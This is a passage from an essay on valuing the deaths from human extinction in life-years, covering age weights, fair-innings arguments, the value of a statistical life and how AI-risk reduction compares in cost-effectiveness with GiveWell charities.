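Dean Jamison and colleagues built a similar graded weight into burden-of-disease estimates in 2006. They wanted to include stillbirths, which DALYs had left out. If a stillbirth counted for nothing and a death just after birth counted for a whole lifetime, a few minutes' difference in the time of death would change the estimate by that much. Instead, they proposed that a child gradually acquires "life potential", starting before birth and continuing after it. They multiplied the years lost in an early death by the share of this potential that the child had acquired.

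In *Against 'the Badness of Death'* (2019), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that thinking about how bad each death is tends to lead people astray when they set priorities in health care. One of her examples is the discussion of McMahan's account. She advises writing down how good each possible outcome would be as a whole, then choosing the best one.

Weighting the years lost by the age at death can give the same outcome different values, depending on the steps that lead to it. Suppose that years lost to a death at birth count for half and years lost to a death at 20 count in full. If one treatment saves a newborn, who then lives to 77, the gain is half of 77 years, or 38.5. Now suppose the rescue takes two steps. A doctor saves the newborn, who would then die at 20, for a gain of half of 20 years, or 10. At 20, a second doctor saves the same person, who lives to 77, for a gain of 57.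 The two steps add up to 67 years, although the person lives to 77 in both cases.

A defender of McMahan could answer that his account concerns what a person has reason to care about at a particular time, which changes as a child grows up. That may be a good account of an infant's interests, but it is harder to use in a policy that lasts many years. Such a policy requires one way to value the outcomes, and the account gives a different value at each age.

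### Surveys about deaths at different ages

In a study published in 1994, Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked people in about 3,000 American households to choose between programmes that would save lives. The median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. Life-years alone don't explain that ratio, because at 2026 world death rates a 20-year-old has only 2.6 times as many years left as a 60-year-old. Murray's age weights raise that figure to 4.3, and adding the 3% discount lowers it to about three.

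The median respondent to the same survey treated saving six people 25 years from now as equivalent to saving one person today, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. This preference is about when a programme saves people, so it doesn't show that respondents thought a 30-year-old's later years were worth less than the earlier ones.

In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that assigns its own values to saving lives at different ages. Respondents valued saving children under five more than saving older people. This fits the deprivation account better than McMahan's, although respondents might have had other reasons, such as the innocence of young children or a duty to protect them.

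Neither survey is enough to set a weight for every age. Cropper's ratio is for adults, so it doesn't show how Americans would compare a newborn with a 20-year-old. IDinsight's comparison puts all children under five in one group, so it doesn't distinguish newborns from four-year-olds, the distinction that matters most to McMahan. It is also unclear how much such answers should count, because people may be wrong about how much a person loses by dying.

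### How much weights on deaths change the total

For extinction, the dispute about newborns matters less than one might expect. Children under five have about an eighth of the life-years, so even ignoring their deaths altogether would lower the total by only that much. The weights in this table are illustrative, and the averages are still over all 8.3 billion people:

| Weight on early deaths | Total (billions) | Years per person | Change |
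|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths count in full | 372 | 44.8 | |
| Deaths before age 1 count for half | 367 | 44.2 | −1% |
| Half at birth, rising steadily to full at 5 | 360 | 43.4 | −3% |
| All deaths under 5 count for half | 348 | 42.0 | −6% |
| Half at birth, rising steadily to full at 20 | 326 | 39.3 | −12% |
| Deaths under 5 count for nothing | 325 | 39.1 | −13% |

How fast the weight rises with age matters more than its value at birth. If the psychological connections that McMahan describes are nearly complete by age five, the loss falls by only a few percent. If they keep strengthening until adulthood, it falls by 12%, because people aged 5 to 19 account for another 130 billion life-years.

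Giving less weight to the deaths of older people changes the total even less. People aged 60 and over would lose 18 billion life-years, about 5% of the total. Matching Cropper's ratio of seven to one would mean counting roughly two-fifths of those years, which would lower the total by 11 billion, or 3%.

These choices affect the value of a programme that saves only young children far more than they do the loss from extinction. Counting each death under five as half a death lowers the loss from extinction by 6%, but it lowers the value of preventing a two-year-old's death from malaria by 50%.

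## Fair innings when everyone dies

Many people think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to be saved than a 70-year-old, even if both would gain the same number of years. The usual reason is that the 70-year-old has already had a fair innings (a phrase from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting). This reason depends on how long people have lived, so neither Murray's weights on years nor McMahan's time-relative interests reflects it.

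People who defend the fair innings idea usually apply it to hospitals and health services that can't treat everyone. If a catastrophe kills everyone, no one is saved instead of someone else, so the idea gives no reason to change the total of 372 billion life-years. A different view, that years after about 70 add little to a life, would cut the total to about 279 billion. Giving extra weight to people whose lives are short would raise the total.

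### Three versions of the argument

The philosopher John Harris gave the argument its best-known form in *The Value of Life* (1985). Harris argues that everyone should have an equal chance of reaching a threshold age, and that the rest of a person's life is a "sort of bonus which may be canceled" if that helps others to reach it (quoted in Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, *Fair innings?*, 2021). The threshold is about 70, the biblical three score years and ten. Below it all claims are equal, so a 15-year-old and a 60-year-old who need the same drug should have the same chance of getting it, even though the 15-year-old would gain far more years. Both should have priority over a 75-year-old.

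The economist Alan Williams preferred a sliding scale. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes a common feeling that people who miss out on a normal span of health have been cheated, and that people who exceed it are living on borrowed time. He treated age at death as a first approximation and wanted to count healthy years. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, gives the weight on each year gained as

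weight = (fair lifetime / expected lifetime)^(1 + r).

A person's expected lifetime is the QALYs they have already had plus those they can still expect, and r measures how much society dislikes inequality. Williams put the fair lifetime for British men at 61 QALYs. In his figures for skilled professionals, the expected lifetime was 66.0 QALYs at age 20, 67.6 at 60 and 73.9 at 80. With r at zero, the weights at those ages are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.83. They fall with age because older people have higher expected lifetimes.

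Adler and colleagues derive another version from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They apply a function g to each person's lifetime well-being, w, and add up the results. The function rises more and more slowly as w increases, so an extra year adds less to the total when it extends a long life than when it extends a short one. They test it on a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old need the same drug and either would live ten more healthy years with it. If well-being is proportional to years lived and g is the logarithm, the drug is worth ln(30/20) = 0.41 for the younger patient and ln(80/70) = 0.13 for the older one, a ratio of about three to one. If g is −1/w, which curves more sharply, the ratio is about nine to one.

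In Ferranna, Hammitt and Adler's simulation for the United States, the logarithm favours the young but treats rich and poor almost equally, which they think matches widely held views. The value of a statistical life (VSL), by contrast, is generally more than 20 times as high for people near the top of the income distribution as for people near the bottom. It also doesn't reliably favour the young, because it depends on what else people could do with their money as well as on how long they have left.

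Since nobody knows how long they will live, a prioritarian also has to decide when to apply g. The ex ante version applies it to the lifetime a person expects. The ex post version applies it to each lifetime the person might have and then averages the results. Both put the younger patient first in Bognar's case, but they treat a small risk of extinction differently. If the risk is 1%, a 20-year-old can still expect to live to about 77 and an 80-year-old to about 88. If g is the logarithm, an expected year for the 20-year-old is therefore worth only about 1.15 times as much as one for the 80-year-old under the ex ante version. The ratio is about two under the ex post version, because g is applied to the short life the 20-year-old would have if the catastrophe happened.

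### Testing the premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Fairness depends on how much good life people get over their whole lifetimes.
2. There is a normal span of life.
3. People who would fall short of it deserve extra weight.

If all three are true, then between two people who would gain equally, the younger should usually come first.

Looking at whole lifetimes has some attractive results. Oliver describes two men who need a liver transplant, one of whom has been blind from birth. A health service that only maximizes QALYs would put the blind man second because a year of his life scores lower, so he would be disadvantaged twice. Williams developed his weights partly to prevent this. Adler and colleagues' functions give a similar result for money. If two people are identical except that one was poorer in the past, that person has the stronger claim to be saved, even though both would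 gain the same from being saved.

The premise is less plausible for suffering. An 85-year-old in severe pain has a strong claim to relief, and it would be cruel to treat their pain as less urgent because they have had many good years. But a defender can limit the argument to prolonging life, which is the only part that matters for extinction.

The normal span is harder to defend. World life expectancy at birth rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to 73.8 in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), and it is still about 15 years lower in Africa than in Europe. If "normal" means what people around you usually get, a 66-year-old in Nigeria has had a fair innings and a 66-year-old in Italy has not, which seems unjust. If it means what a human life ought to contain, 70 is one of several possible cutoffs, and a person's claim drops when they reach that birthday for no good reason.

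Only Harris's version depends on this premise. Prioritarians don't need a norm, because for them every extra year matters a little less than the one before. Williams's formula includes a norm, but the norm multiplies everyone's weight by the same factor, so changing it doesn't affect how people's claims compare.

Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, suggested asking people how much extra weight they want to give the worse-off. Respondents consider two groups of equal size, with life expectancies of 78 and 73. They choose between a policy that adds two years for everybody and a targeted policy that adds four years for the worse-off group and nothing for the other. The total gain is the same, so anyone who prefers the targeted policy cares about the gap. The interviewer then lowers the four years to three, and then to two, to see when people switch.

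Someone who still prefers the targeted policy at two years would deny the better-off group two years without helping anyone else. A prioritarian would have switched by then, since extra years for better-off people still have some value. So would anyone using Williams's own weights, which are never zero. One can therefore give extra weight to people with short lives without wanting to shorten long lives.

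The evidence that the public wants such weights is mixed. In the survey by Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw, respondents favoured the young when patients could live out a normal lifespan, but the young also had the most years to gain. A better test of fair innings is the case where every patient would gain five years. Respondents then tended to favour the middle-aged, which fitted a concern for productivity better than fair innings. Oliver asked 50 people, mostly postgraduate students, to choose between patients with different lifetime health. The rule they most often followed changed from case to case, and he concludes that it may be better to vary the rule with the context than to look for a universal one.

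### The charge of age discrimination

Critics say the argument is a polite form of discrimination against old people. Williams accepted part of this, writing in 1997 that his principle requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) distinguishes two sources of this discrimination. Maximizing QALYs already favours the young, because they usually have more years to gain. Fair-innings weights favour them further to make lifetimes more equal, which may reduce total health.

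In 2001 Williams described the two sides as asking each other "how would you like it if" questions. One side asks how you would like it if you had paid for health care all your life, never used it, and then heard that you were too old to be a priority. The other asks how you would like it if your child couldn't have a life-saving treatment because an old person had paid more in taxes.

The best answer to the charge is Murray and Acharya's defence of age weights, that everyone can expect to live through every age. People who die young get less life than others under any rule, and a rule that puts the young first is meant to help them. The answer is weaker for people who are already old when a health service adopts the rule. They would get lower priority now without having had higher priority when they were young, which is a reason to introduce the rule slowly.

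None of this makes preventing extinction discriminatory, because nobody loses a treatment on account of their age.

### A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30

Bostrom offers a case that seems to count against favouring the young. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition and will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose of a therapy, and whoever gets it will live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger.

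He uses the case to compare four ways in which age could affect how well off a person is:

| What makes a person better off | Who is worse off | Stronger claim to the therapy |
|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | People close to death, mostly the old | The 20-year-old |
| More years already had | The young | The 10-year-old |
| More years in total | Anyone whose whole life will be short | Neither |
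| Reaching about 70 (a "full cup") | Anyone who will die before about 70 | Neither |

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if worse-off people get priority. Old people can't wait long for better medicine, so counting them as worse off supports an earlier launch.

The case is a good objection to counting only the years someone has already had, but it doesn't refute any of the three versions of the fair innings argument. For Harris, the patients have equal claims because both are below 70. Under Williams's formula, both have an expected lifetime of 30 years, so they get the same weight (assuming equal health). A prioritarian compares g(50) with g(30) for each patient and gets the same result for both. In Bognar's case the lifetimes differ, since one patient would die at 20 and the other at 70. These versions depend on how long a life will be in total, and current age matters only because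 someone who dies today dies at their current age.

Bostrom prefers the total-years view to the view that counts years already had. But he argues that in wealthy countries the young count as better off on the total-years view, because they will benefit from decades of medical progress, and that people aged around 80 have the shortest total lifespans. In the world as a whole, however, the young have shorter total lifespans than the old. At 2026 death rates, a 20-year-old would die at 77.3 on average and an 80-year-old at 88.5. Even if death rates fell by 1% a year, the 20-year-old would reach only about 83.

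### The full cup

The "full cup" view and Harris's fair-innings view both use an age of about 70, but they value the years after it differently. On the full-cup view, a year of life at 75 does a person little good because they have already had a full life. Harris accepts that the year may do them a lot of good, but thinks they should give it up if someone younger needs the same treatment. When nobody younger needs it, he has no reason to count that year for less, while a defender of the full cup still does.

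Bostrom rejects the full cup because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it. Old people today are often ill, lonely or in pain, and they don't have much to look forward to. More years like that may understandably have limited appeal, but this doesn't show that a healthy year at 75 would be worth less than one at 45.

He adds that old people often disagree with the view. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they valued a year in their current state at eleven-twelfths or more of a year in excellent health. People asked to answer on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

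A defender of the full cup could reply that a life has stages, such as growing up, finding work, and perhaps raising children and seeing them settled, and that someone who has been through them has had most of what a life offers. More years would be pleasant but would add less, even in perfect health. The hospital study doesn't refute this, because its patients weighed time against health, and someone can want very much to go on living while agreeing that they have already had most of what a life offers.

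The reply makes it plausible that later years add somewhat less to a life, but it doesn't explain why their value should fall to almost nothing at 70. Plenty of people start new work or relationships after that age. Bostrom's objection is strongest for a future in which medicine restores youth. If lifespans stay ordinary, old age will still bring illness, but a health adjustment already accounts for that, based on how ill people actually are. The full-cup estimate is best treated as a lower bound on the loss.

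### When nobody is chosen over anybody

Broome suggests keeping fairness separate from goodness. Suppose a health service can't treat everyone and gives priority to people who are otherwise healthy, because they would gain more QALYs. Broome thinks this does the most good but is unfair to people with other health problems. He would count the good in full and then ask whether the unfairness is a reason to do something else. Preventing extinction saves everyone, so there is no unfairness to weigh against the good.

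Fairness can also concern how a risk is spread. Broome thinks it is fairer to expose 10,000 people to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death than to expose one person to certain death. A risk of extinction is spread about as evenly as a risk can be, since everyone alive faces it.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would still affect people unequally, because some would have lived 80 years and others a few days. If it happened tomorrow, everyone would die at their current age, and the standard deviation of their lifespans would be about 22 years, compared with about 14 years without the catastrophe. Someone who cares about inequality between lifetimes therefore has a reason to think extinction is worse than the lost years alone would make it, even though no doctor or official has chosen between people.

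### Years lost before 70

By Visic's figures for 2026, 7.72 billion people, or 93.0% of the world's population, are under 70. If they all died now, they would lose an average of 39.0 years each before age 70, or 301 billion years in total. The average across everyone alive is 36.2 years, counting zero for people aged 70 or older.

About 22 billion of those years would be lost even without the catastrophe, because at 2026 death rates about 1.7 billion of these people would die before 70. The catastrophe itself would take 279 billion years of life before age 70, which is 75% of the full total.

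| Threshold | Share of people below it | Average shortfall if everyone dies now | Life-years lost before the threshold | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 93.0% | 36.2 years | 279 billion | 33.6 |
| 75 | 95.9% | 40.9 years | 307 billion | 37.0 |
| None | | | 372 billion | 44.8 |

The last two columns use the 2026 life table to account for people who would have died before the threshold. The average shortfall doesn't account for them, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of life-years lost.

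Counting only the years people would live before age 70 leaves out about 93 billion life-years. People who are already 70 or older would live only about 6 billion of those years, and people now under 70 would live the other 87 billion after they turn 70. For a child under five, the cut-off excludes about 11 of the 74 remaining years.

Harris's argument doesn't justify cutting bonus years from the total. He would sacrifice those years only to help someone else reach the threshold, and in an extinction the sacrifice would help nobody. Anyone who uses 279 billion as the total is relying on the full-cup view and should defend that view instead.

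### Williams's weights at three ages

The figures below apply Williams's formula to the loss at ages 20, 50 and 80. They are in life-years instead of QALYs, and the fair lifetime is the world's life expectancy at birth, 73.8 years.

| Age | Years left | Expected age at death | Weight, r = 0 | Weighted years | Weight, r = 1 | Weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.3 | 77.3 | 0.95 | 54.7 | 0.91 | 52.2 |
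| 50 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 0.92 | 27.7 | 0.85 | 25.5 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 88.5 | 0.83 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 5.9 |

If r is 0, the 20-year-old's weight is 73.8 / 77.3 = 0.95, so the 57.3 years lost count as 54.7 weighted years. The 20-year-old loses 6.7 times as much as the 80-year-old without weights, 7.7 times as much with weights if r is 0, and 8.8 times as much if r is 1. Oliver left r out of his calculations because no value of it is widely accepted.

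Applying the weights with r at zero to everyone alive lowers the total from 372 billion life-years to about 352 billion. This drop means very little because it depends on the fair lifetime chosen. All the weights are below 1 because everyone alive can expect to live past the fair lifetime of 73.8 years. If the fair lifetime were 77.9 years, the total would be 372 billion again. Williams designed the formula to compare people's claims, and it can't measure how bad it would be for everyone to lose their lives at once.

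The weights are mild because they use the lifetime people can normally expect. They could instead use the lifetime people would have if they died now, which is closer to the intuition in Bognar's case. The weight at age 20 would then be 73.8 / 20, or 3.7, compared with 0.9 at age 80. But applying 3.7 to all 57 years the 20-year-old stands to gain would be a mistake, because after 40 of those years they would be 60 and no longer badly off by this standard.

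### How much extra weight for short lives adds

A prioritarian function avoids that mistake because it gives less weight to each additional year a person lives. Its results aren't in years, but they can be converted by finding the lifespan that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the given mix of lifespans. When lifespans are unequal, this equivalent lifespan is shorter than the average, and the gap grows with the priority given to people who die young.

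People alive today would live an average of 79.1 years without the catastrophe and 34.3 with it, a loss of 44.8 years. If g is the square root, which gives modest priority to short lives, the equivalent lifespans are about 78 and 30 years, a loss of 48. If g is the logarithm, they are about 77 and 24 years, a loss of 53, which is 18% more than the loss in the plain average. These figures use the ex post version and treat all years as equally good.

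The more sharply curved function that Adler and colleagues also use, −1/w, doesn't work here. The equivalent lifespan after a catastrophe would be only about three years, because babies born in the final week, 0.03% of the population, would count for more than everyone else combined. Adler and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming everyone has already lived through at least one period. McMahan would give these babies less weight than adults, so the two approaches differ most on newborns. Anyone who uses a prioritarian total should check how much of it comes from the first weeks of life.

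### Programmes for one age group

Fair-innings weights are more clearly useful when a funder compares preventing extinction with a programme that helps people of a particular age. The funder then has to choose between people, and should apply the weights to both options.

With Williams's weights and r at zero, the average life-year lost in an extinction counts for 0.95, and a year for an 80-year-old counts for 0.83. The weights therefore raise the value of preventing extinction relative to a programme for 80-year-olds by about 14%, or by about 29% if r is 1. Relative to a programme that saves two-year-olds, they lower it by 2% or 3% with r at zero. Harris's version gives no numbers for people over 70, but 93% of the people who would die in an extinction are below his threshold and would have a full claim.

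## What the conversion does to comparisons with other causes

Counting life-years instead of lives lowers the relative value of reducing AI risk by a factor of about 1.5 compared with programmes that save young children, and raises it by a factor of about five compared with programmes that save 80-year-olds. This changes which option ranks first only if their costs per life saved were already fairly close. Estimates of the cost of reducing AI risk differ by a factor of about 1,000, so the conversion rarely determines the ranking.

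### From cost per life to cost per life-year

A commenter on Lewis's post assumes a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut that chance to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If the same cut took $100 million a year for 30 years, each life would cost $375.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives costs per life saved for the programmes it funded in 2022–24: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for malaria nets. At $375 per life saved, AI safety is 9 to 15 times cheaper.

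These programmes mostly save young children. At 2026 world death rates, a two-year-old can expect to live another 74 years, and the average person alive another 44.8. The charities therefore cost between $47 and $74 per life-year, compared with about $8.40 for AI safety. AI safety is still cheaper, but by a factor of six to nine.

The order changes when the costs per life are closer together. In the next table, the cost for the malaria medicine is from GiveWell, and the other two costs are invented.

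| Programme | Cost per life | Years left | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for 80-year-olds | $1,000 | 8.5 | $118 |
| AI risk reduction | $3,000 | 44.8 | $67 |
| Malaria medicine for young children | $4,000 | 74 | $54 |

The treatment for 80-year-olds is the cheapest per life saved but the most expensive per life-year, and the malaria medicine is the reverse. Malaria nets cost $5,500 per life saved. Converting to life-years changes whether nets or AI risk reduction is cheaper only if AI risk reduction costs between about $3,300 and $5,500 per life. Below that range AI risk reduction is cheaper by both measures, and above it nets are.

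The ratio of 74 to 44.8 is 1.65, which is probably a little high for malaria. Most of the children saved live in sub-Saharan Africa, where a young child has perhaps 67 years left. With separate life tables for each country, the average for everyone alive is about 43.5 years. The ratio of 67 to 43.5 is 1.5. If a quarter of the deaths prevented were among older people with 45 years left, the ratio would be 1.4.

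Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 83 million expected lives. At the charities' $4,500 per life, one could spend up to $374 billion on that cut and still match their cost-effectiveness. (With 7.8 billion people and $3,000 per life, the limit is $234 billion.) Counted in life-years, the limit falls to $226 billion, because the cut would save 3.72 billion expected life-years and a charity that saves two-year-olds for $4,500 each spends $61 per life-year.

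The Oxford Prioritisation Project did this calculation for a donation of £10,000. It found that, counting only lives, the money would have to cut the risk by 4 × 10⁻⁸ of a percentage point to match the Against Malaria Foundation. Counting life-years raises the requirement to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. Barry, who reports the figure in a comment, says the same money would cut the risk by only 10⁻⁹ of a point in Lewis's model. That is too small by a factor of 40 for lives and 66 for life-years, so the Against Malaria Foundation comes out ahead on both measures.

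### Years lost per death for other causes

Applying the 2026 death rates to the world's population gives about 63 million deaths a year, with an average of 21 or 22 years of life lost per death. Children under five account for about 8% of those deaths but a quarter of the lost years. In an extinction, the average loss per death would be twice as large.

COVID-19 mostly killed older people. *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (Pifarré i Arolas et al., 2021) found an average loss of about 16 years per death.

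| Death | Years lost | Compared with the average death in an extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria at age 2 | 74 | 1.65 |
| Extinction, average | 44.8 | 1 |
| All causes, 2026 | 21–22 | 0.48 |
| COVID-19 | 16 | 0.36 |
| Any cause at age 80 | 8.5 | 0.19 |

The COVID-19 figure matters for an argument by Jones. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in 2020, by reducing economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar effort to reduce it might be worthwhile.

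The analogy with COVID-19 compares risks of death, and it is stronger when measured in life-years. A 0.3% risk of losing 16 years to COVID-19 is an expected loss of about 0.05 years per person, while a 0.3% risk of losing 44.8 years to an AI catastrophe is an expected loss of about 0.13. An AI risk of 0.11% would match the expected loss from the 0.3% risk from COVID-19. But as Jones says, there is little reason to think the response to the pandemic was the right size, so it is a weak guide to how much to spend on anything else.

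### GiveWell's values for deaths at different ages

GiveWell's unit of value is the benefit of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year, rather than a life-year. GiveWell (2025) assigns 84 units to preventing the death of a newborn, 127 at ages 1 to 4, 134 at ages 5 to 9, 86 at age 40, and 12 over age 80. Preventing ill health equivalent to the loss of one healthy year is worth 2.3 units. Preventing the death of a two-year-old is therefore worth as much as preventing the loss of about 55 healthy years, although the child would have lived another 74 years.

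Applying GiveWell's full set of values to everyone alive in 2026 gives an average of about 94 units per person. A child aged 1 to 4 counts for 1.35 times that average, compared with 1.65 times the average in life-years. AI risk reduction compares somewhat better under GiveWell's values than under plain life-years because they give less relative weight to very young children.

GiveWell's values for deaths at different ages have changed a great deal. In early 2019, when they mostly reflected its staff's views, GiveWell valued a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. After IDinsight's survey in Kenya and Ghana, it valued both at 100. It then surveyed about 70 of its largest donors to get values for narrower age groups. If "child" meant anyone under five, a child's death counted about 0.6 times as much as the average person's in early 2019 and now counts 1.35 times as much. That change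 is larger than the change from counting lives to counting life-years. GiveWell describes its current approach as unsatisfactory and plans to revisit it.

GiveWell requires programmes to do at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is about 0.003 units per dollar. A programme can therefore spend at most $56 per unit or, using these values, about $5,200 to save the average person alive. To qualify, AI risk reduction would have to cost less than about $435 billion for each percentage point of risk removed.

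In 2026, GiveWell lowered the bar from eight times the benchmark because it expects more funding and can therefore pay for more programmes (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). At the old bar, a percentage point of risk was worth only about $325 billion.

The funder behind that commitment also made a larger change. Its global health programme will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice as much as before, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At that price, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $372 billion in unadjusted life-years, or $290 to $320 billion if only healthy years count. The same cut was worth half as much before July 2026, when the funder raised its limit because it expected to have more money.

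A funding bar is the price of the least cost-effective programme that still gets money, and the best programmes do much better. GiveWell estimates that its latest grant for vitamin A supplements is 25 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. To match that, AI risk reduction would have to save lives for about $1,300 each. GiveWell's estimates also include benefits besides survival, such as higher incomes later in life, which a comparison of life-years leaves out.

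### Using the same rules on both sides

A young child's death loses about 1.3 to 1.65 times as many life-years as the average death in an extinction when both are calculated with the same life table, discount rate and age weights. If those assumptions differ, the ratio can fall almost anywhere from 0.8 to 3.8.

| Rule for the child, aged 2 | Rule for extinction | Child's loss | Average loss in extinction | Ratio |
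|---|---|---|---|---|
| World table | World table | 74 | 44.8 | 1.65 |
| Reference table | Reference table | 87 | 55 | 1.6 |
| World table, 3% discount | World table, 3% discount | 29.7 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| Reference table | World table | 87 | 44.8 | 1.9 |
| Reference table | World table, 3% discount | 87 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| DALYs of the 1990s | World table | 35 | 44.8 | 0.8 |

The last two rows are easy to produce by accident. Someone who takes a malaria programme's cost per DALY from a recent burden-of-disease study, and discounts the loss from extinction because economists usually do, gets a ratio of 3.8. Someone who finds an older cost per DALY for the malaria programme and compares it with 44.8 years gets 0.8, which makes the child's death look like the smaller loss. Either mistake changes the ratio by a factor of more than two, which is more than converting lives to life-years does.

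Comparing the costs takes the same care, because GiveWell's cost per life is an average over grants it has already made, while most figures for AI safety are guesses about what extra money would achieve. The first billion dollars might fund much better research than the hundredth, so an average over past AI safety work would be a poor guide to the next donation.

### Lewis's cost per life-year

In Lewis's model, money reduces risk by less. The model assumes a 1% risk of extinction from any cause over the century, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Spending $1 billion in a year cuts that year's risk by a hundredth, or about one in a million. Lewis puts the average reduction slightly higher, at 1.3 in a million, and multiplies it by 247 billion life-years to get about 330,000 life-years saved.

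Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reports a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Both can be right because the model draws its inputs from probability distributions, calculates a cost per life-year for each draw, and averages the results. Draws in which the money achieves very little have very high costs per life-year, which raise the average.

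An example with two equally likely outcomes reproduces the gap. Suppose $1 billion saves either 600,000 life-years or 60,000. Dividing $1 billion by the mean of 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year. But the cost per life-year is $1,667 in the good case and $16,667 in the bad case, for an average of $9,167.

If C is the cost and B is the uncertain benefit, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of C/B is at least as large as C divided by the average of B. A donor with a fixed sum who wants to save as many life-years as possible on average should use C divided by the average of B. Someone who funded many such projects would pay about $3,000 per life-year overall, because the successful projects would save most of the life-years.

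Correcting the number of life-years lowers both figures:

| Life-years at stake | Cost divided by mean benefit | Mean cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 247 billion (Lewis) | $3,000 | $9,200 |
| 340 billion (corrected, 2018) | $2,200 | $6,700 |
| 372 billion (2026) | $2,000 | $6,100 |

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk was probably not the most cost-effective option on a person-affecting view, but that it compared well with extra health spending in rich countries. Both conclusions still hold after the conversion. Malaria nets, at $74 per life-year, are still about 27 times cheaper than the lowest figure in the table.

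Only different assumptions about the risk would change that. Lewis thought the model's inputs were fairly conservative by the standards of people who work on these risks, and noted that anyone who believed the risk was ten times higher, or ten times easier to reduce, should adjust the result by the same factor.

### Lives and years in money

Governments usually compare safety programmes in money, and the method they choose determines whether age matters. One method uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the VSL is $10 million. An agency that uses one VSL for everybody values saving a five-year-old and an 80-year-old equally.

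The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) is the value of one expected year of life. If the VSLY is the same at every age, the value of preventing a death is proportional to the years the person has left. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for using life-years in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004), on the grounds that saving a young person does more good than saving an old one.

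The two methods can't both be right for everyone. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, shows that the same risk reduction can be valued accurately per life, per life-year or per QALY, but that at most one of these values can be constant with age. For a short-lived reduction in risk,

VSLY at age x = VSL at age x / remaining life expectancy at age x.

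If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million at every age, a life-year is worth about $260,000 at age 40 and nearly $1.2 million at 80, using the world life table. Agencies usually assume that either the VSL or the value of a life-year is constant, because the evidence on how they vary with age is poor. In Hammitt's examples, the choice between these assumptions can change the value of a one-year reduction in risk at birth or at 80, relative to its value at 40, by up to a factor of three. If the reduction lasts for the rest of a person's life, the factor can exceed ten.

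Wage data fit neither assumption. *A Tale of the Tails*, by Kniesner and Viscusi, estimates the VSL from the extra wages that American workers receive for dangerous jobs. In 2022 dollars, the VSL is $6.1 million at 18, rises to $14.3 million at 46, and falls to $9.4 million at 62, roughly following income. An 18-year-old has far more years to lose than a 46-year-old but usually much less money, so a low VSL at 18 is weak evidence that young people value their lives less.

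There are no comparable wages for children or for most people over 62. Extending the curve to younger ages would make a young child's life worth almost nothing, and Kniesner and Viscusi see no empirical basis for that. They generally prefer one VSL for all ages, for reasons of fairness. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for older people, which it dropped after a political outcry. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children.

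Preventing extinction benefits every age group at once, so these disputes matter less than they do for a rule that mainly protects one age group, such as a rule about car seats. Interpolating linearly between the three measured ages, and holding the VSL constant outside them, gives an average of about $9.5 million over the American population. That is a fifth less than the flat $12 million that Kniesner and Viscusi use for comparison. The real curve is higher than this estimate in middle age, so the true gap is probably smaller. If the VSL were otherwise a flat $12 million, doubling it for children would raise the average by about a fifth.

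Discounting can cause a larger error. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate the VSLY as

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L)),

where L is remaining life expectancy and r is a discount rate of 3%. The average is $516,000. This is the price of a discounted year, and a person with 40 years left has only about 23 of those, which makes their life worth $11.9 million. Multiplying $516,000 by the 41.1 undiscounted years that the average American has left would give $21 million, nearly twice the VSL it came from.

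### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for this century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, and 5% for nuclear war gives a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An average American's risk of dying in such an event in the next ten years is then about 1%.

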